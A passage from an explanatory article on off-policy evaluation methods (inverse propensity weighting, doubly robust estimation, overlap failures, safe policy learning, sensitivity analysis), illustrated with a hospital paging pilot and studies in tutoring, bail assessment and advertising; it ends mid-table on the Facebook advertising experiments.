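Analysts can also avoid weights entirely. They fit a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each action in each situation, and average its predictions for the actions that the target policy would take:

V̂(model) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a).

This is *outcome modelling*, also known as the direct method. In the pilot, the model could be the percentages in the table, which give 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.848. A real tool has dozens of inputs and few patients with any one combination of them, so the model has to generalise and can do so badly. Suppose it predicts 0.70 for paged high-risk patients instead of the true 0.80, and is right about everyone else. The estimate falls to 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.808, which is below the pilot's 0.831, so the hospital would reject a rule that would have helped its patients. Collecting more records won't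 help if the model has the wrong form.

One reason to expect such errors is that analysts typically fit the model without regard to the target policy, as Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. The model may then be accurate for actions that are common in the log but inaccurate for the ones the new policy would choose.

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

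V̂(DR) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ],

where r̂(x, π) is the model's prediction averaged over the target policy's actions. It resembles the estimator that subtracts β, but with a separate prediction for each case in place of that constant. In the example, the faulty model expects 210 good outcomes among the 300 paged high-risk patients, and the log has 240. The extra 30, each with a weight of 1/0.75, add 40 good outcomes per 1,000 patients. The model was right about unpaged low-risk patients, so they add no correction. The estimate goes from 0.808 back to 0.848.

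Statisticians developed this technique from the 1970s on for incomplete data, and internet advertisers later used it to estimate the effects of new features. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to evaluating policies.

### What each estimator gets wrong

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are correct. If both are wrong, the errors multiply. The propensities would be wrong if, for example, the log gave the probability of a page for high-risk patients as 0.60 when it was really 0.75.

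| Estimate of a value that is really 0.848 | Wrong model | Wrong propensity | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.808 |
| IPS | 0.848 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| SNIPS | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Doubly robust | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.858 |

Dudík and colleagues derive the bias of each estimator. For outcome modelling, it is the average of the model's error, Δ, over the actions the target policy would take. For IPS, it depends on how far ϱ, the true propensity divided by the recorded one, is from 1. For the doubly robust estimator, it is the average of (1 − ϱ)Δ. In the last column, Δ is −0.10 and ϱ is 0.75/0.60 = 1.25 for the 40% of patients at high risk, so the bias is 0.4 × (−0.25) × (−0.10) = 0.010.

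SNIPS comes close with the wrong propensity mainly because the two groups have similar outcomes. The error gives high-risk patients 45% of the total weight instead of 40%, which matters little when the groups' success rates are 80% and 88%. It would matter much more if the rates were 20% and 88%.

The doubly robust estimator is not always the safest choice either. If an analyst swapped the pilot's two paging probabilities, the recorded propensity for paged high-risk patients would be 0.25, a third of the true value. The correction would then be three times too large, and the estimate would be 0.928, twice as far from the truth as the faulty model's estimate alone. The average weight would be 3, so anyone who checked it would notice the error.

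Dudík and colleagues compared the estimators on nine public datasets in which every example has a correct label, so the true answer was known. They simulated a log by choosing a label at random for each example and recording only whether it was right. They then estimated how often a classifier would be wrong, and repeated this 500 times for each dataset. Outcome modelling with a simple linear model had by far the largest bias. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, as expected when the propensities are known, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller overall error.

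With real data, an estimate can have a narrow margin of error and still be wrong. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, used about 10,000 records from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN to estimate the click rate of a policy whose measured rate was 0.00420. Outcome modelling gave a 95% interval from 0.00438 to 0.00474, which excludes that rate. The intervals from the weighting and doubly robust estimators were about 20 times as wide but included it. An interval around a model's estimate reflects the noise in the data but not the chance that the model is wrong.

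### How companies use these estimates

Online companies mostly use off-policy evaluation to screen candidates and then run an A/B test to decide, according to *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026). But in the paper's 10,000 simulated comparisons of two fairly similar algorithms, comparing the average results of the two groups in an A/B test picked the worse algorithm 27% of the time. IPS applied to an old log from one of the algorithms picked the worse one only 9% of the time, although its separate estimate for each algorithm was noisier.

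This is because IPS estimates both algorithms from the same records. If the log contains unusually keen visitors, both estimates rise and the difference between them changes little. In an A/B test, one group may by chance contain keener visitors than the other, which changes the difference. Konishi and colleagues therefore apply weighting to the A/B test's own data, and on logs from a video service their method matched the accuracy of existing methods with half as much data. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) also builds off-policy estimators into the design of the test. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses records from old tests to judge whether a policy that keeps learning while it runs is worth deploying.

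These methods help only if analysts estimate the right outcome. Lee and colleagues studied push notifications at a large online marketplace that wanted more customers to make a purchase or booking within 30 days. Because 30 days was too long to wait, its system learned from a same-day signal. Customers who showed the signal were more likely to buy, but the messages that did best on it tended to do worst on later sales, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. This is weak evidence because it covers only five messages, though a later live test showed a similar reversal. The hospital would risk the same mistake if it chose a paging rule based on how fast nurses respond.

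### Choosing exercises for students

*Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) shows how the estimators behave when nobody recorded the propensities. This study of online tutoring used four logs to look for better ways to choose the difficulty of a student's next exercise. Two logs came from the ASSISTments platform, one from the programming game RoboMission, and one from Pix, a service that teaches digital skills.

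The researchers first placed students and exercises on a single scale with the Rasch model, in which a student of ability z answers an exercise of difficulty d correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(z − d)). A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct one scores the exercise's difficulty minus that of the easiest exercise in the collection. The best policy under this measure gives students hard exercises that they can still solve. The score measures how well a policy chooses difficulty, and the researchers don't claim that it measures learning.

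To get propensities, the team fitted a bell curve to the difficulties that students of each ability had received, separately for the first exercise, the second and so on. The weights also had to allow for a changing population, because some students stop early. The new policies were bell curves too, with five adjustable numbers, which they chose to maximise one of four estimates: IPS, SNIPS, doubly robust, or a variant of IPS that pools the logging policies of all rounds. They fitted everything on 80% of the students and evaluated the results on the rest.

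| Log | Students | Answers | Present policy (SNIPS) | Best new policy (SNIPS) | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2015 | 14,567 | 473,582 | 0.882 | 1.093 | 24% |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 4,066 | 97,571 | 0.641 | 0.686 | 7% |
| RoboMission | 20,556 | 258,670 | 1.981 | 2.426 | 22% |
| Pix | 100,000 | 2,978,909 | 2.171 | 3.016 | 39% |

Girard and colleagues published several diagnostics with these results. One is the typical distance between the difficulty their fitted logging policy predicted and the difficulty the student got, which ranged from 0.35 for ASSISTments 2009 to 0.93 for RoboMission. They treat a large distance as a sign of poor propensities. This is only partly right, because a system that varied difficulty at random would also produce large distances, and weighting needs that variation. The team did find real failures with this check, and dropped three rounds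 of RoboMission where the bell curve didn't fit at all and the first round of Pix, where every student got the same exercise, so there was no overlap.

Another diagnostic compares the Rasch model's predictions with students' actual success on held-out data. The gap was 0.02 to 0.03 for three of the logs and 0.11 for ASSISTments 2009. This helps to explain the sharpest disagreement in the study, over a policy that gives each student the difficulty the Rasch model considers ideal. On the 2009 log, outcome modelling with the same Rasch model estimated this policy's value at 0.787, compared with 0.651 for the present policy. SNIPS estimated it at 0.537, compared with 0.641 for the present policy. Girard and colleagues conclude that the log doesn't support the gains the model predicted from harder exercises. An analyst who used only outcome modelling would have chosen a policy that probably makes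 things worse.

On the 2015 log, the IPS estimate for the Rasch-ideal policy was 0.804, below the present policy's 0.881, while the estimates from SNIPS, outcome modelling and the doubly robust estimator were all well above the present policy's. Dividing the IPS estimate by the SNIPS estimate gives the average weight, which is 0.74 here but should be close to 1. So the log or the fitted propensities probably cover this policy's choices poorly.

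For Pix, IPS and SNIPS disagreed even about the system's own policy in the final round. The reference value was 1.981, while IPS gave 1.781 and SNIPS gave 2.171. Pix starts students on easy exercises and moves them to much harder ones, so records from early rounds get tiny weights when analysts evaluate the final policy. IPS still counts those records in its denominator, which pulls the estimate down. In SNIPS, those records have almost no effect, so the estimate depends mostly on late rounds, where scores are high.

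On three of the logs, all the learned policies scored higher than the current one under every estimator, which is fairly good evidence that they would do better. The size of the gain is much less certain. For the best Pix policy, the estimated gain is 25% with outcome modelling, 39% with SNIPS and 53% with IPS.

Agreement between estimators also can't rule out a shared error. All of these estimates use an ability score computed from each student's complete history, including answers given after the exercise being evaluated. A live system wouldn't have those later answers, and would have to start each new student at the average. Students may also have chosen some exercises themselves, using knowledge of their own abilities that the log lacks. The study didn't try the new policies on students, so there is no live comparison like Yahoo!'s or Bing's. Girard and colleagues ask operators of tutoring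 systems to vary exercises deliberately and to publish, along with the data, a description of how the system chose them.

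## When the logs contain no case of the proposed action

The pilot's log could be used to answer questions about other rules because the tool had, at random, paged some patients of each kind and not others. Many real rules have no random element. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of eligibility for food assistance in the United States and the score used in liver transplantation. Public bodies favour fixed rules because people can see how they work and hold someone to account for them.

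Suppose the pilot never paged a high-risk patient, and the new rule would page all 400 of them. The weight for each of these patients is the new rule's chance of paging (1) divided by the pilot's chance (0), which is undefined, and the logs contain no paged high-risk patient to apply a weight to. A longer pilot with ten times as many patients would not help, because analysts would learn more precisely how high-risk patients do without a page but would still have no records of any who were paged.

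Software may still print an estimate. IPS would give 0.528, because it counts the good outcomes of low-risk patients and in effect assumes that every high-risk patient does badly. SNIPS would give 0.88, because it applies the low-risk patients' success rate to everyone. If pages work as they did in the original pilot, the true value is 0.848. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) gives the error of IPS as the average outcome of the missing actions, weighted by how often the new rule would take them. Here the error is 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32, which is the gap between 0.528 and 0.848. Outcome modelling also gives an estimate, but Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that many models fit the records equally well and disagree about the missing cases.

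### How many records still count

Often the log contains a few cases of the proposed action. Suppose the pilot had paged each of the 400 high-risk patients with probability 0.02, and 8 were paged. Each of the eight would have a weight of 1/0.02, or 50. One more death among them would lower the estimate by 0.05, about three times the difference in value between the new rule and the original pilot's policy.

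*Effective sample size* measures this loss of information. It is the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the reweighted ones:

n(eff) = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

In the original pilot, 750 patients have a weight of 1/0.75 and the other 250 have a weight of zero, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,333 = 750. With eight high-risk pages, the weights still add up to 1,000, but their squares add up to 20,800, so the effective sample size falls to about 48.

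The idea comes from survey research, where statisticians call it the design effect. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) traces it to a 1965 book by Kish. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends checking it routinely when a live system learns from its own logs, because a small value makes it hard to know how good a new policy is.

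But a large value can be misleading, as the case with no high-risk pages shows.

| High-risk patients paged | Effective sample size | Average weight | What the log can say about the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 400 | 750 | 1.0 | A fairly precise estimate |
| 8 of 400 | 48 | 1.0 | An estimate that one patient can move by 0.05 |
| None of 400 | 450 | 0.6 | Only a range |

The effective sample size rises from 48 to 450 when the last eight useful records disappear, because the formula uses only the weights of existing records and the remaining 450 low-risk patients all have the same weight. The average weight is 0.6, which shows that the log has no match for 40% of patients. Analysts should therefore check both numbers, preferably within each risk group.

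*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) notes that the formula also has the flaw of not accounting for outcomes. A proposed alternative multiplies each weight by the size of the outcome before applying the same formula. For bad outcomes in the original pilot, this gives 114, because only 114 of the 750 matching patients had one. For good outcomes, it gives 636. The result depends on whether the hospital counts recoveries or deaths, even though the records are the same. The smaller number is the more useful warning when harms are rare.

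### Ranges for an untried action

If the log contains no pages for high-risk patients, it still shows how low-risk patients do without a page. They are 60% of the population and 88% of them do well, so they contribute 0.528 to the new rule's value. Anywhere from 0% to 100% of high-risk patients could do well with a page, which adds between 0 and 0.4. The new rule's value therefore lies between 0.528 and 0.928. Paging nobody would give 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.768, so the new rule could be much better or much worse.

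The range is 0.4 wide because the new rule would take an untried action for 40% of patients. For any outcome between 0 and 1, the width equals the share of people for whom the new rule would take an action that the log doesn't contain. If a change meant untried actions for only 2% of patients, the range would be 0.02 wide, which the hospital might accept. More records would reduce the sampling error at the two ends, but the ends would stay 0.4 apart.

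Assumptions can narrow the range. If the hospital assumes that pages do not make high-risk patients worse off on average, then at least 60% of these patients would do well if paged, and the lower end of the range rises to 0.768. If it also assumes that paged high-risk patients do no better than paged low-risk patients, of whom 90% did well, the upper end falls to 0.888. Statisticians call these assumptions *monotone* because they specify the direction of an effect but not its size.

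Another kind of assumption limits how fast outcomes can change as the risk score changes. The hospital's present tool, which scores patients from 0 to 100, never pages below 40. Suppose that 90% of paged patients with a score of 40 do well, and that this rate changes by at most half a percentage point for each point of the score. Then between 87.5% and 92.5% of patients with a score of 35 would do well if the tool paged for them. At a score of 30 the range is 85% to 95%, and at 10 it is 75% to 100%. In general, if m(x) is the average outcome of an action at score x, the assumption is

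|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ λ |x − x′|,

where λ is the largest change allowed per point. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use it to calculate bounds on a policy's value without assuming overlap or a correct outcome model. In two partly simulated examples, their bounds contained the true value and were tighter than bounds without the condition.

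The bounds are reliable only if λ is, and λ can't be checked where the log has no data. Analysts can measure how quickly outcomes change among paged patients with scores above 40 and assume that the same limit holds below. But pages for healthier patients might take nurses away from sicker ones, so that the effect of a page changes sharply somewhere below 40, and the log would contain no record of this. The monotone assumptions can't be checked there either. In the pilot, pages helped low-risk patients by 2 points, which makes it more plausible that pages would not harm high-risk patients but doesn't test that assumption.

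### Choosing the rule with the best worst case

Ben-Michael and colleagues use such bounds to choose a new rule when the old one was fixed:

1. Split each candidate rule's value into two parts. Where the candidate agrees with the old rule, the log has the outcomes. Where it disagrees, they are unknown.
2. Choose an assumption about how outcomes vary, such as a Lipschitz condition, and keep every outcome model that satisfies it and agrees with the records. These models give a lower and an upper bound for each untried action in each situation.
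3. Widen the bounds to allow for sampling error, so that they hold for all situations at once with a chosen probability, for example 80%.
4. Calculate each candidate's worst-case value, using recorded outcomes where it agrees with the old rule and the unfavourable bound where it disagrees.
5. Choose the candidate whose worst case is best.

The old rule is one of the candidates, and its value does not depend on any untried action. The method therefore replaces it only if a new rule would be better even in the worst case the assumption allows.

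Suppose the ward must choose between paging for every high-risk patient and paging for none. The same log can lead to different choices, depending on what the hospital assumes. With no assumptions, the worst case is 0.528 for paging and 0.768 for not paging, so the method would choose not to page. If the hospital assumes that pages do no harm on average, the two tie at 0.768, and any downside to paging would make the method choose against it. If the hospital could justify assuming that at least 70% of paged high-risk patients would do well, the worst case for paging would rise to 0.808, and the method would choose paging.

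This caution can mean missing some of the possible improvement. In an artificial example by Ben-Michael and colleagues, one action was better for everyone, but the old rule used it only for people at level 10 or above on a scale. The method extended it down to level 4, which improved the average outcome by 2.5%. Using it for everyone would have improved the average by 4.2%, but at the lowest levels the bounds were too wide to rule out harm.

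*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) describes a similar procedure for choosing among several actions. It estimates the bounds from one part of the data and uses the other part to search for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to the Public Safety Assessment, which helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide on what terms to release people after arrest. It includes a flag for the risk of new violent crime. The assessment adds up points for factors such as a pending charge or past violent convictions, and raises the flag for everyone with four or more points and no one with fewer.

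The data came from a field experiment with 1,891 first-arrest cases before one judge, who saw the assessment in 948 randomly chosen cases. New violent crime followed in 109 cases. The experiment did not randomise the flag itself, so there was still no overlap, but the researchers could compare cases with the same number of points, with and without the assessment. They could then make assumptions about the effect of showing the assessment, which probably varies less between defendants than the crime rate does.

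They first looked for a better threshold. They assumed that the effect could change with each point by at most three times the largest jump between neighbouring point totals. This limit was 0.047 for cases without a flag and 1.3 for flagged cases. A limit of 1.3 rules nothing out, because an effect on a probability can't be larger than 1. The data therefore gave some information about the effect of removing flags but none about the effect of adding them.

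The researchers also had to decide how bad a violent crime is compared with a flag, which can make detention more likely and so burden the defendant and the county. If a violent crime is between 1 and 11 times as bad as a flag, the method raises the threshold from four points to six, the highest total in the data, and removes 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, it keeps the old threshold. The switch comes at 11 because, in the worst case the bounds allow, removing a flag would raise the chance of a violent crime by about one in eleven.

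Next, the researchers kept the threshold at four and changed the points for each risk factor, now assuming that the factors' effects add up without interacting. When violent crime was given little weight relative to a flag, the method gave past violent convictions fewer points or none. It returned to the original points once a crime was given five times the weight of a flag. For someone who gives a crime the weight of eight flags, the earlier analysis would remove nearly all the flags, while this one would leave them in place. The two analyses used the same data but different assumptions and sets of candidate rules.

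The assessment also recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying first. For this overall recommendation, the method kept the existing rule unless a violent crime counted as no worse than a recommendation of cash bail. The effects were small, and there were few relevant cases. For example, the assessment had recommended cash bail in only three cases with a new-crime score of 3.

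### What the guarantee covers

Ben-Michael and colleagues call their rules safe because they prove that the chosen rule is at least as good as the old one if the true outcomes satisfy the assumption. This holds exactly with unlimited data, but with a real sample it holds only with a chosen probability and up to an error term. The error term is larger for more flexible sets of candidate rules and shrinks as the sample grows.

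The formal guarantee is loose at the size of the Dane County study. One part of the error term is 14C√(ln(1/δ)/n), where C is the largest utility, n is the number of cases and δ is the added probability that the guarantee fails. For 1,891 cases and δ = 0.1, this is about half of C. Combined with bounds that hold with 80% probability, the theorem would guarantee with about 70% probability that the new rule is worse than the old one by at most half the largest utility, plus a further allowance. Such formulas are conservative by design, and the real risk may be much lower. In practice, most of the protection comes from the wide bounds and the option of keeping the old rule.

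The guarantee also concerns the average, so a rule can pass while making some group worse off. In *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024) estimate the probability that each group would do worse under the new rule, and limit the average of these probabilities. One small group could still face a high risk. They used this method to revise a scoring system from the Vietnam War that rated the security of regions and influenced where American commanders ordered air strikes. The revised rules rated most regions as more secure and gave less weight to military factors. The extrapolation also depends on a prior, which is a set of assumptions the analysts state as probabilities before they see the data.

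Human decision-makers add another unknown, because a flag affects a defendant mainly through the judge, and nobody has seen how the judge would respond to a flag on someone with two points. Ben-Michael and colleagues extend their method by bounding both the judge's decisions and the outcomes, and taking the worst case of each. When they penalised the judge's use of cash bail instead of the flag, they found no change that was safe once they allowed for sampling error. The assessment had little effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' behaviour, so the data could not show that a different version would do better.

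This weakens the case for removing 95% of the flags. If a flag hardly influences the judge, it does the defendant little harm, and a violent crime is then probably far worse than 11 flags. With a violent crime weighted that heavily, the method would have kept the old threshold.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Analysts can ask experts what would have happened under the proposed action, instead of reporting a range. A doctor might look at a high-risk patient's record and estimate the chance of a good outcome if a page had been sent. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies how to add such guesses to the doubly robust estimator, which corrects an outcome model with weighted records. The guesses can go into the outcome model, the weighted correction, or both.

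They found that using the guesses only in the outcome model is safest, because the real outcomes in the correction can then offset errors in the guesses. If the guesses are also used in the correction, their errors pass into the final estimate, which can be worse than one made without guesses. In simulations, consistent errors in one direction harmed the estimates much more than random errors did. They also tested the methods on hospital records of patients who received potassium through a drip, with a language model guessing the results of other doses. Using 100 guesses in the outcome model alone gave the smallest error.

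The proof that this estimator is right on average assumes known propensities and overlap. If the pilot had paged no high-risk patients, there would be no overlap for that group and the proof would not apply. Suppose a doctor guesses that 90% of high-risk patients would do well with a page, when the truth is 80%. The outcome model gives 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.528 = 0.888, which is 0.04 too high, and there are no paged high-risk patients to correct it. With 300 paged high-risk patients, the correction would remove the error. With eight, it would remove the error on average but add a lot of noise. Expert guesses are therefore safest where the log has some cases, because the estimate relies on them completely where it has none.

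Doctors' time is expensive, so *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used five language models to make the guesses. Each model read a summary of a patient's condition and some medical guidance, then predicted the patient's blood potassium or sodium level after a different dose. A formula converted the prediction into a score between 0 and 1, with 1 for a level in the normal range.

The researchers used records from one group of patients to predict the average score in another. When the groups were women and men, who had received similar doses, there was little error to remove. When the first group had received low doses and the second high doses, the models' guesses cut the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. This is encouraging because ordinary estimates do worst in that case. The benefit levelled off after about 700 guesses for potassium and 500 for sodium, and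 averaging two models' guesses was no better than using the better model alone.

This method may work less well on the ward. Doctors understand well how potassium levels respond to a dose, and a single blood test shows the result. But whether a page prevents a death depends on how busy the nurses are, what they find and what they do next. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only outcomes based on a single measurement. They also checked the models' individual predictions only for the doses patients had received, since no record shows the result of any other dose.

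The rule for when to stop adding guesses uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the data cover the possible doses, and suggests stopping when it is close to its maximum. But a wrong guess about a rare dose raises entropy as much as a right one, so entropy can show that more guesses would add little variety, not that the guesses are accurate.

### Borrowing records from other sites

Another hospital may already page for some of its high-risk patients. Suppose that 88% of high-risk patients there do well with a page and 70% without one. Unpaged high-risk patients do 10 points better there than at the home hospital, perhaps because the other hospital has more nurses. If analysts copy the 88%, they estimate the new rule's value at 0.880. If they instead assume that paged patients also do 10 points better there, they expect a 78% success rate at home and estimate the value at 0.840, much closer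 to 0.848. But the home hospital has no paged high-risk patients, so analysts can't use its log to check that assumption.

Natsubori and colleagues turn this idea into a general estimator. It groups sites with similar average outcomes, reweights their combined records to resemble the site of interest, and uses an outcome model to adjust for the remaining differences. The estimate is right on average if some site in the group has tried each action the new policy might take, and if the model correctly predicts how the sites differ for every action and situation. The researchers don't expect the second condition to hold in practice. Adding sites to the group reduces noise by supplying more records, but makes that condition harder to meet.

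They tested their estimator on data from a video app in which nearly every user had watched nearly every video, so the right answers were known. They created ten artificial sites with different mixes of users and recorded 100 choices at each. At the site of interest, they treated up to 80% of the videos as new. Pooling all the records gave a large bias throughout, while their estimator stayed accurate. With only one record per video at that site, their estimator's average squared error was about a seventh of the best alternative's.

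This was an easier test than a group of real hospitals would be. The artificial sites differed in their users and in the videos they tended to show, but the same user responded to the same video in the same way at every site. In real hospitals, the same page for the same patient may have different effects because staffing, training or the distance to intensive care differs. The grouping method could miss this, since two hospitals can have the same average outcome for different reasons.

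### Staying with familiar actions

Analysts can also avoid the gap by considering only rules they can evaluate from the log. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), Matsson argues that existing records can be used to evaluate a new treatment policy only if it stays close enough to current practice. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), a paper in this thesis, applies the idea to rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. A decision tree groups patients whom doctors treat similarly, and the new policy gives everyone in a group one of the treatments doctors most often choose for that group. By the tree's estimates, the policy therefore always overlaps with current practice, and doctors can read it.

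This could help where doctors treat similar patients differently for no good reason. But if most doctors choose the wrong drug for a group of patients, the policy will recommend that drug for the whole group, and it can never recommend a drug that nobody has used. Where the present rule is fixed, the method would change nothing, because the most common action for each kind of patient is the one the rule already takes. On a ward that has never paged for high-risk patients, it would recommend never paging for them. To find out whether pages would help, the hospital would have to page for some of these patients, for instance a small share chosen at random.

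Even where doctors' treatment choices vary, hidden confounding can distort the comparison. Matsson notes that no statistical test can verify that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

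## When people acted for reasons the logs do not show

Analysts could trust the pilot's estimates because a lottery decided whom to page. Suppose instead that nurses had decided and the log was the same. Among high-risk patients, 80% did well with a page and 60% did well without one.

Suppose also that pages do nothing for high-risk patients. The difference comes from a trait nobody recorded, such as being alert enough to tell a nurse that something feels wrong. Of high-risk patients with this trait, 90% do well, compared with 40% of those without it. Patients with this trait are also more likely to get a page.

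| High-risk patients | Paged | Good outcomes | Not paged | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait (280) | 240 | 216 (90%) | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Without the trait (120) | 60 | 24 (40%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| All (400) | 300 | 240 (80%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |

The analysts see only the bottom row. If the new rule pages all 400 of these patients, 300 of them will do well, the same number as now. Adding the 528 low-risk patients who do well without a page gives a value of 0.828. This is slightly below the present 0.831 because 150 low-risk patients no longer get a page that helped them a little.

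IPS, SNIPS, outcome modelling and the doubly robust estimator all still give 0.848, and more records would make this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. The usual diagnostics also look fine, with an average weight of 1 and an effective sample size of 750. From the log, analysts would estimate that every high-risk patient had a 0.75 chance of a page, when the chance was really 0.86 with the trait and 0.50 without it.

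### How strong the hidden factor would have to be

Analysts can't measure a factor that nobody recorded, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) traces one common version to work by Rosenbaum in 1987. The analyst pairs each treated person with an untreated person who looks the same on record, and then allows their odds of treatment to differ by up to a factor Γ (gamma):

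1/Γ ≤ π₁(1 − π₂) / [π₂(1 − π₁)] ≤ Γ,

where π₁ and π₂ are the two people's probabilities of treatment. As *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* (2016) explains, the chance that a particular member of the pair was the treated one then lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). If Γ is 1, the chance is one half, as in a lottery. If Γ is 2, it can be anything from one third to two thirds.

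On the ward, analysts could match each of the 100 high-risk patients without a page to one with a page. At the success rates in the table, both patients would have the same outcome in about 56 pairs. Only the paged patient would do well in about 32 pairs, and only the unpaged patient in about 12. If pages had no effect and Γ were 1, the probability of a result at least this favourable to paging would be about 0.002, the same as that of 32 or more heads in 44 coin tosses. The probability could be as high as 0.056 with Γ at 1.5 and 0.25 with Γ at 2.

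The evidence for paging therefore no longer meets the usual 5% standard once Γ reaches a little under 1.5. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) calls this value of Γ the sensitivity value. A larger log would raise the sensitivity value, but never above 32/12, or about 2.7. The trait on the ward multiplies the odds of a page by 6, which is well above that limit, so the conclusion would not hold against a trait this strong.

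Whether a given Γ is reassuring depends on how people made the decision. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) studied Chilean pupils who had to repeat a school year, and found that repeating made them less likely to repeat again later. The result held as long as the odds of repeating differed by no more than 34% between matched pupils. That margin may be enough if a formula decided who repeated, but it is small if the decision was up to teachers who knew the children.

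Rosenbaum's bound can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst case in every pair and a hidden factor that predicts the outcome almost perfectly. If even one person was certain to get the treatment, the true Γ is infinite, although the two people in most pairs may have had nearly equal chances of treatment. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* points out that even Hammond's study of smoking, with a threshold of about six, could count as fragile by this standard, and looks for a measure of average bias instead.

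The *E-value* takes account of both links, from the hidden factor to the treatment and from the hidden factor to the outcome. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived the bound behind it, which holds for any number and any kind of hidden factors. Suppose a factor is A times as common among treated people as among untreated people, and multiplies the chance of the outcome by B. It can then inflate the ratio between the two groups' outcomes by at most AB/(A + B − 1). The E-value is the strength that A and B would both need, if they were equal, to explain the whole result. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for an observed risk ratio RR above 1:

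E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For high-risk patients the risk ratio is 0.80/0.60 = 1.33, so the E-value is 2.0. The trait is twice as common among paged patients (80% against 40%) and multiplies the chance of a good outcome by 2.25 (90% against 40%). These two ratios give a bound of 2 × 2.25/3.25 = 1.38, which is just enough to account for the observed 1.33.

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends also calculating the E-value for the confidence limit, naming what the hidden factor might be, and comparing it with factors the study measured. The 95% interval for the ward's risk ratio starts at about 1.13, which has an E-value of only 1.5. If a recorded factor such as the patient's age were related to both pages and outcomes by ratios of 1.5, it would be easy to believe that an unrecorded one was too.

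No general scale makes an E-value of 2.0 large or small. If the hospital counts bad outcomes instead of good ones, the rates are 20% and 40%, and the E-value rises to 3.4 for the same patients and the same trait. Measured this way, the trait is also stronger, because patients without it are three times as common in the unpaged group and six times as likely to do badly. A good E-value can still mislead, as it did in a study of a stroke registry.

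### Looking for an effect where there can't be one

Another way to look for hidden confounding is a *negative control*, a comparison in which the treatment can't have had an effect. If a difference appears anyway, something else must have caused it.

Suppose a network fault stopped some of the pages that nurses sent for high-risk patients. If 80% of the patients whose pages were lost did well, like the patients whose pages arrived, the nurses' choice of patients explains the apparent benefit. If only 60% did well, like the patients for whom nobody sent a page, the benefit probably comes from the page itself. This would be a strong check, because nurses chose both groups of paged patients in the same way. But with 20 lost pages, the analysts would have to distinguish 16 good outcomes from 12, and chance could easily hide that difference.

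The control can also be an outcome that the page couldn't have changed, such as a fall the day before. If paged patients had fewer falls, the two groups already differed. If both groups fell equally often, the analysts can rule out only hidden factors that also affect falls. For example, being able to speak up might improve a patient's chances of surviving an emergency without preventing falls, so the check would pass even though the estimate was wrong. A failed check also doesn't show how large the error is, because the hidden factor may affect falls much more or much less than it affects survival.

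### The Facebook experiments

Passing such checks is weaker evidence than matching the result of an experiment. The largest comparison of this kind, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), used 663 randomised experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. In each, Facebook kept a random group of users from seeing an ad. The other users were eligible to see it, and in the median experiment 77% of them did.

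Comparing the random groups gave the true effect. The researchers then set the control group aside, as if the advertiser had never had one, and compared eligible users who saw the ad with eligible users who didn't. They used two methods to adjust for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how likely each person was to respond. One method matched users with similar propensities to see the ad. The other, double machine learning, works much like the doubly robust estimator.

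They measured *lift*, the extra responses caused by an ad as a percentage of those that the same people would have made without it.

| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
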